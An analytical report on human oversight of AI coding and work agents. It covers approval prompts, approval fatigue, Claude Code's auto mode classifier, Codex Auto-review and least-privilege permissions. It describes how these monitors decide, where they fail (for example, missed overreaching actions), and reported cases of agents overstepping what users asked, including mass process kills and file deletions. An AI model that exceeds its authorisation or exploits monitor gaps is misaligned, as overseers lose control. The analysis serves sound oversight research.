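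The main weakness of relying on an agent to ask questions is that it asks when it detects uncertainty, so it is least likely to ask about a mistake it has not noticed. In Ritchie and colleagues' tests, for example, a question might have exposed the brand-name error. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A developer can also change how often an agent asks by releasing a new model, even if the firms using it have not decided to loosen their controls.

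Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. In Anthropic's data, questions were more common than interruptions. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that the agent asks through a dedicated tool, not those at the end of an ordinary reply. The two studies also cover different users and model versions. It is therefore unclear whether agents or users stop work more often, even within a single product.

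### What customers' agents do

In the API sample, Anthropic found some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, for 80 percent of tool calls, and some human involvement for 73 percent. Only 0.8 percent of the calls looked irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

In a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions, and the sample covers only part of Anthropic's traffic. The article doesn't report how many of these actions had a person involved. If the overall rate applied, about 2,200 would have had no one involved, but firms may guard irreversible actions more or less carefully than others.

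Counting by tool call also makes irreversible actions look rarer than counting by completed job would. A coding agent may edit files 200 times in one job, and its user can undo every edit. The refund agent may look up an order, check a date, draft a reply and send it. Only one of their 204 calls, or about 0.5 percent, is irreversible, but that call is part of one of the two jobs. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so this effect could be large.

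The figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said a call had no person involved, but sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, a record may contain a customer's message because the agent is moderating it, not because the customer is directing the agent. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound on human involvement. That bound applies only to what the records contain, and any later review inside a firm's own systems would raise the true share.

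Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of API calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow agents more independence. In Claude Code, though, users interrupted more on complex tasks. The two results are compatible because someone must be present to interrupt, and the API sample includes agents that run unattended.

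Anthropic reports that most of the actions were low-risk, but its risk scores allow only rough comparisons. Agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own received an average score of 2.2 out of 10, below the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. It also excluded any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by one firm would not appear in the results.

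### Could agents already do more alone?

Anthropic describes its findings as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this on the smooth growth in the longest turns and on its own staff getting better results with fewer interventions. It also compares turn lengths in Claude Code with an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

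METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, while a turn length is the time the agent ran. Suppose a programmer needs five hours to move a program to a new database and an agent does it in 30 minutes. METR would count five hours, and the Claude Code log would show 30 minutes. A 42-minute turn could therefore contain more than five hours of human work. METR also tested models without interruptions or real consequences. And a firm would rarely let an agent work alone on a task that it fails half the time.

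Anthropic points out most of these differences and states in a footnote that it does not reason across the two measures. But in the main text it concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle. Baumann and colleagues likewise compare their 55-minute figure with a METR estimate of 12 hours, but neither comparison establishes that models can handle more latitude than users give them.

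A fairer comparison would estimate how long a person would need for the tasks users delegate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, did this for Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. They used an AI model to read requests from a 0.1 percent sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of these users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 percent. These figures don't show whether the agent completed the work, and they count a user who sent one such request in a month the same as a user who sent fifty. But many users had begun to try tasks as long as those in METR's tests, so any gap in early 2026 between what agents could do and what users asked them to do may have shrunk quickly.

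Even if agents can handle more freedom than users give them, that alone is not a reason to give them more. A shop may keep its approval step because a wrong payment costs more than a minute of a clerk's time, however capable the agent is on average. Anthropic earns more when customers use its agents more, so it has less reason than the shop to consider that much caution appropriate.

### One person, several agents

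Johnston and colleagues also measured how many agents people run at once, which affects how closely they can watch each one. In one week of June 2026, about 67 percent of users with business accounts never had two Codex agents working at the same time. Within OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of users never did, and 28.6 percent had five or more running at once at some point. The paper's main text gives no approval or interruption rates. OpenAI employed or paid all six authors.

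The heaviest users inside OpenAI, at the 99th percentile, ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. Watching all of it in an eight-hour working day would mean following about nine agents at once. Some of that time is waiting, because the measure includes gaps of up to 30 minutes. Even so, nobody can watch that much work as it happens, so these users must rely on technical limits, automated checks or a review of the results. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so their figures show how heavy use can get but don't represent most firms.

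Anthropic's June report estimates who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It likewise contains no new auto-approve or interruption rates. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent performed about 16 actions per request when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user kept control of the details. The estimates come from a classifier that can attribute only decisions that appear in the session, so they don't show whether the user understood the agent's choices.

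The work also changed over those months. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14 to 21 percent. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20 percent. A developer can often test a bug fix before anyone else depends on it, but a bad deployment can reach customers immediately, and tests may not catch an error in an analysis. Supervision that suits bug fixing may therefore be too light for the uses that are growing.

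Both companies have since changed how often their agents ask for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewing agent for Codex. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar change for several plans, so new users on those plans are no longer asked by default to approve each action. Any later increase in sessions without manual approval could come from the new default alone, even if users trust the agent no more than before.

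## Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the agent displays before it runs a command or changes a file, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default. It suggested that many users approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent and cited approval fatigue as a reason to build the check. The higher figure may reflect fewer bad requests from the agent rather than less careful users, and neither post gives the period it covers.

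### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3 percent of the harmless ones because the agent has misunderstood the task or they would rather do the step themselves. A user who caught every dangerous request would approve 96.9 percent of all requests, and one who caught none would approve 97.0 percent, so approval rates would not show which user was catching the dangerous requests.

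The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is better evidence that users read, because they usually have to know what is in a plan to object to it. But rejecting a plan may only mean asking for changes, and a prompt to list the files in a folder gives a user much less to disagree with. Part of the gap between prompts and plans therefore comes from their content rather than how closely people read them.

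A better way to find out whether people read prompts is to plant a dangerous one and count how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

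| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reported the 800 and the 6, and the other two inner cells of the table follow by subtraction. Testers did worst on the commands that the software also missed, refusing only 5 percent of those it allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If equally inattentive people had reviewed whatever the software allowed, people and software together would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the software alone. People who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely, but the experiment did not test that.

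Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 percent, not much more than the 3 percent of ordinary prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Approval fatigue could explain this drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

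Long sessions don't explain most of the failures, since about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. They may have been in the habit of approving commands from their own work, failed to understand this one, or seen the danger and not cared.

That last possibility is a serious weakness of the experiment, because the project was artificial and the testers had no code or data of their own at stake. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete the firm's customer records. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic also commissioned the study, sells the alternative and does not list the commands. The result is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but it doesn't establish how often they do in their own work.

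The comparison was also with typical testers rather than careful ones. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, handing approval to the software is "arguably a regression". The developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the software resists attack.

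People did much better in a separate experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of agent actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually blocked roughly 60 percent of these overreaching actions. That figure is inferred from the results for another group, whose 35 members used standing rules and blocked 97 of 245 such actions, or 40 percent. The first group's rate was 20 percentage points higher.

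Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They judged only 18 actions, and more than a third of these overstepped, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The study also grouped actions by consequences anyone can recognise, such as spending or deleting, whereas Claude Code usually shows the raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Such prompts give the reviewer much less information than a plan or a preview of file changes. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which the user can't see from the prompt.

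### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

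About 77 percent of these practitioners also said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that works, skimming routine prompts does little harm. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted command, which should have prompted this extra care. Both results can be true, since the testers were different people in an artificial setting. The results may also differ because people overestimate how reliably they notice unusual requests.

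Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lower for any single type, ranging from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside tools.

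Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or audited records of what their agents did.

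Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others, for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't explain why, since it measured knowledge and habits at the same time. Still, it gives firms little reason to expect that a warning email about agent accidents would make their staff read prompts.

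All these answers are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the submissions they received, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they did not ask which actions developers had approved in advance.

### Users who remove the prompts

Many users no longer see approval prompts for some kinds of action. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Claude Code then runs matching commands without asking. A narrow permission, such as one for a program that tidies code layout, removes only prompts for harmless commands.

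A large share of these permissions, and possibly most, were not that narrow. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs scripts. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because the agent can write a script that does almost anything and then run it. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the percentages cover all active users or only those with a standing permission. If they cover all active users, almost everyone who had written a permission had in effect allowed everything; if they cover only those with a standing permission, about half had.

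Users began 25 percent of interactive sessions with prompts switched off. That fits Anthropic's earlier data, in which use of auto-approve rose with experience. The 97 percent approval rate counts only prompts that appeared, so it leaves out the decisions of users who found prompts so tiresome that they turned them off.

A standing permission removes the approval step entirely, unlike careless clicking. It may still be sensible if something else limits the agent. Some interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* paid less attention to prompts because their agents worked in a sandbox. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in a sandbox. Its earlier post describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and giving an agent network access breaks the isolation.

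*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made the action's effect clear (a few involved both). Because the paper has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, it can't show how risky it is to switch prompts off.

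### From inattention to lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents does reviewers more lasting damage than tiredness, which they can recover from after a break. The argument builds on Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which an operator who only monitors a system does the underlying work too rarely to stay good at it and loses track of what the system is doing. A more reliable system makes this worse because the operator has fewer failures to practise on.

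Mitchell and colleagues extend this to approving plans, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Writing a plan requires looking for evidence, comparing options and noticing what is missing. Someone who approves an agent's plan can skip all of that, and after enough approvals may no longer be able to do it well. For example, a clerk who hasn't decided a refund for a year would be slower to see that the agent has misread the returns policy.

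Mitchell and colleagues' main evidence about how people oversee coding agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. It reports that the developers rarely watched an agent work, and put their effort into planning with it beforehand and checking the result afterwards. To save time on checking, they relied on the agent's plan and on passing tests, the two shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues single out. They also skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

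One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched.

The interviews document shortcuts, but Dhanorkar and colleagues did not test what the developers could still do without an agent, so the study does not show whether their skills declined. The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a volume of work that nobody can read in full, whereas Mitchell and colleagues see a future of "suboptimal control". Passi is an author of both papers. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary, and at least one still read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents and also employed the researchers.

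Balepur and colleagues tested more directly how agents affect their users, in an experiment with students. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports their finding that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the work without the agent. This fits Bainbridge's point about operators who lose track of a system, but it does not show that experienced people lose a skill they once had.

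Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from studies of operators of automated systems, people supervising several unmanned vehicles, doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these people was overseeing an AI agent. The comparison is partly reasonable, since they had all handed over part of a task that they might need to take back. But a developer who reviews an agent's code still reads code all day, which is closer to the original work than watching a dial is. An agent's output also varies more than a dial's readings, so a reviewer has more to miss.

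Agents may also be too new for anyone to have measured a slow loss of skill. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had used them for a median of 12 months. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 12 of 21 respondents already named gradually losing their own understanding of the codebase as a leading concern.

### Would fewer decisions work better?

Mitchell and colleagues want firms to save people's scarce attention for decisions that need judgement, rather than ask them to read every prompt more diligently. A firm can set limits within which an agent acts without approval, let software check anything that requires no judgement, and have the agent finish a coherent piece of work before a person reviews all the changes together. For the remaining decisions, they recommend some deliberate friction, for example requiring reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to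 state what evidence would change their mind. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose organisational remedies, but don't test any of them on people who oversee agents. They say the person who reviews an agent's work should not also benefit from its approval, and firms should drop output targets that punish people for checking slowly. Firms can also plant errors to find out when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The paper cites research on baggage screening, where airports insert images of dangerous items into X-ray scans to test their staff. Anthropic's experiment was a one-off version of the same test. Measures such as role separation and scheduled breaks have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired.

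A more optimistic view is that people oversee agents well enough when they face fewer decisions at better moments. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans supports this. Rejecting one plan can redirect a whole task, and reading a plan takes less effort than reading a hundred commands, although a hundred prompts at a 3 percent refusal rate would produce three refusals, more than a single plan can. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99, also found that developers control agents mainly through planning and supervision.

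In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

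Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help but doubt that they are enough. An explanation helps only a reviewer who is still alert and skilled enough to question it, and no interface can fix a shift that is too long. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much a firm must change besides the prompts.

Yan's results suggest that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to improve oversight. In the group with standing rules, each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped. Few of these actions went ahead because a rule allowed them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs that differed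 in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

An agent may also do something different from what it proposed in the plan a person approved. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action, but the agent didn't do what the interviewee expected. A plan to remove old backups may be sensible, but the command that carries it out can delete the wrong folder. A reviewer who reads only the plan will not catch that, so the firm also needs a limit on what the agent can delete, or a way to restore deleted files.

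A high rejection rate does not show that people would catch a dangerous plan. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, and still overlook a harmful step in a plan they like. Anthropic reports no test of this. A firm could test it by hiding a harmful step in an otherwise good plan and counting how many reviewers object.

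## What changes when software approves an agent's actions?

If people approve most requests without reading them, a firm can have software check them instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions before they run. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

### How auto mode decides

Some actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, Claude Code first applies any fixed rules the user or the firm has written, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of the current project without further review. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

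The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names that action. Anthropic said when it launched the mode that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

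When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. In a run started by a script, there may be no one to ask. Claude Code originally ended such runs, but now it continues them without the blocked action.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so it can weaken both those questions and the approval prompts as checks on the agent.

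In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of the overreaching actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current rate may differ.

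### From preview to default

Auto mode began in March as a preview for Team plans, which small organisations use. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In June, Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced it for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A July release dropped the opt-in step for these customers, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

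The larger change came on 14 August, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Vonk had chosen auto mode months earlier but still saw making it the default as different, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it (Vonk, 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*).

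Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first, but from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and cloud provider. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions still start with manual approval. The documentation gives no date for the change, but *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described the default as covering every plan by 23 November.

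On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox and must ask for approval to do anything beyond its limits, such as contacting a blocked website. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests in place of a person. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

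Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent could carry out 9,280 within the sandbox. The software reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

The reviewer therefore approves about 99 percent of requests, but, as with human reviewers, a high approval rate proves little about how well it judges them. OpenAI separately tested whether the reviewer catches dangerous requests, using invented cases in which an agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible that the user had not intended. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of them. Real cases may be harder or easier to recognise.

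Codex also stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A firm can replace part of the reviewer's policy with its own, which then takes precedence over an employee's version. The standard policy is public, but customers may not know it exists. One customer noticed that Auto-review accounted for a large share of the month's 12,092 turns and asked on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, what triggered it and whether they could disable it.

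### What firms do with auto mode

Anthropic has published four customer cases, all favourable. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Their agents connect to systems that hold sales records, support tickets and company data, so the classifier checks much more than programming work.

At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents run experiments overnight. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a Nuro engineer describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes) for review. At both firms, people now review the work at the end, so the reviewer's workload matters more.

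The same Nuro engineer had begun building his own version before auto mode existed, in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He shelved it when auto mode came out. Auto mode's classifier also decides most of the sensitive cases that his prototype left to people.

Staff at three of these firms still make some decisions themselves. The Nuro engineer approves each action when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Gusto, a cloud engineer checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. These are individual habits as much as company rules, so another employee at the same firm may work differently.

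Gusto also found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check works, but mistaken blocks could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as in the March test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know how many would have caused harm.

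### What administrators can fix centrally

An administrator can set the starting mode for the whole firm or turn auto mode off. The firm can forbid particular commands, and neither a developer nor the classifier can override the ban. It can also require a person's approval for commands such as sending code to a shared repository. By default, the classifier treats little beyond the current project as trusted, so the firm can list other repositories, storage and internal websites to trust.

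Rules that a firm writes for the classifier in ordinary language are weaker than fixed rules. A developer can override many of them by adding a personal exception, and Anthropic warns administrators not to treat them as a hard boundary. A firm that wants certainty has to use the fixed rules, which match commands as written, so someone has to anticipate how the agent will phrase each command.

Anthropic decides the rest unless a firm intervenes. Customers cannot change the limits of three and 20 blocks, and the built-in rules change with new releases. In March, those rules blocked an agent from sending code directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. They now allow it by default, although a firm can still protect that branch in its code-hosting system. Anthropic has also added restrictions. The March post described more than 20 blocking rules, and the documentation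 now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, including merging a pull request that no person has approved. A firm that keeps the built-in rules gets all these changes automatically.

Other releases have changed oversight in the same way. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) describes a July release that let the agent continue if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds, and that Anthropic documented only afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, the company is due to merge ordinary chat with agent work on Team plans on 1 December unless the organisation's owner opts out, and in February 2027 for everyone still on the old version. Administrators who want to keep control of these settings have to read the release notes.

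### Is it safer and faster?

Apart from its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's main evidence on ordinary use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the company did not report how many sessions it compared, so the margin of error is unknown.

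Users chose their own mode at the time, which weakens the comparison. Some people, like the Gusto engineer, return to manual approval for dangerous work. If many do, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the classifier is no better than a person at preventing them. People may also use auto mode for longer tasks, in which more can go wrong, and this would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

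Anthropic's percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode leads to more serious harm overall. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Auto mode comes out worse whenever the system flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind, or how much harm the system missed.

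It is also unclear how much approving people did in the "manual" sessions. Many Claude Code users had given standing permission for whole classes of commands, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions. Some of the gap may come from that suspension. If so, users still benefit, but a firm could get part of the benefit without auto mode by banning those broad permissions.

The productivity figure has similar weaknesses. Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Early adopters may already produce more code or have tasks that suit agents better. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, or the time colleagues spend reviewing them. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which is expected because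 auto mode is designed to remove interruptions.

The staggered rollout allows a better test. On 14 August, many individual and Team users moved to auto mode without choosing it, while Enterprise users did not. Anthropic could compare how harm and output changed in the two groups over the following weeks, counting all sessions rather than only flagged ones. The groups differ, but enthusiasm for auto mode would not have determined who was in each.

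### Has control moved or gone?

Whether auto mode tightens or loosens control depends on what the user did before.

| Before auto mode, the user | What auto mode changes | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Started sessions with prompts switched off | Adds a check, but only if the user agrees to switch | Tighter for those who switch |
| Had allowed all shell commands or any script | Suspends that permission and checks the commands | Tighter |
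| Approved prompts by habit | Replaces an inattentive person with a model | Probably tighter |
| Read each command carefully | Replaces a careful person with a model that misses some dangers | Looser |

The case that control has moved is strongest for the middle two rows. The classifier applies the same policy to the first action and the five-hundredth, and a firm can extend that policy to every employee at once. Anthropic reports that an agent in its own offices tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, and that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person at the end of a long session might have approved them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of substitution.

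The argument that people are no longer in the loop is strongest for the last row. The default applies to careful and careless users alike, but those who had already turned prompts off by default keep that setting unless they accept the change. The vendor then supplies the agent, the model that checks it and most of the rules, and it earns more when agents run for longer. A gap in the vendor's standard rules affects every customer that relies on them, whereas a careless clerk who misses a bad refund harms only one shop. Even if the policy is the same everywhere, a model still has to interpret it, and OpenAI cautions that its reviewer can make mistakes and is not a deterministic guarantee.

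For now, the first reading fits the typical user better, because the check that auto mode replaced often barely worked. It fits high-stakes work less well, and Anthropic recommends that people still review important changes to production infrastructure. The default no longer prompts this review, so a firm following the advice has to identify those changes and require approval for them.

Willison is still waiting for independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, much as the kitchenware shop caps refunds at €50.

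## What are agents allowed to touch, and who decides?

Setting an agent's permissions involves several separate choices. Suppose the kitchenware shop adds an agent to tell customers when their orders will arrive. The agent needs only a delivery date, but the database that holds it also contains every customer's name, address, past orders and complaints.

### Five choices about one delivery date

The shop has to choose which account the agent uses to log in to the database. It could lend the agent a clerk's account, which can also change addresses and cancel orders. It could use a service account (an account made for software) that the newsletter program and the stock system already share, but that account can read the whole customer list because the newsletter goes to everyone. Or it could create an account just for the agent, with only the access the job requires. This takes longer, but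 the shop can later switch the agent off without locking out a clerk or stopping the newsletter.

The agent's account can let it only read the database, or both read and write to it. This agent has no need to write, and if it could, it might wrongly change a date it had misread. IDC (2026), a market research company, advises firms to make read-only access the default and to report every month what share of their agents can write.

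Read-only access covers far more than a delivery date, so the shop can limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. Here the list needs only one entry, which returns the delivery date for a given order number. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or a customer tricks it. The entry should also cover only the orders of the customer who is asking, or someone could type in a neighbour's order number. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of Kovant, gives a similar example in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*. An agent may have permission to look up people's preferences, but when it books a trip for one person, it should see only that person's.

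The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a password or a digital token. A thief who steals a permanent credential can use it until someone notices. If the database issues a new credential for each lookup, and each one expires after five minutes, a stolen copy soon becomes useless. The agent can still do damage within those five minutes, so the shop needs the list as well.

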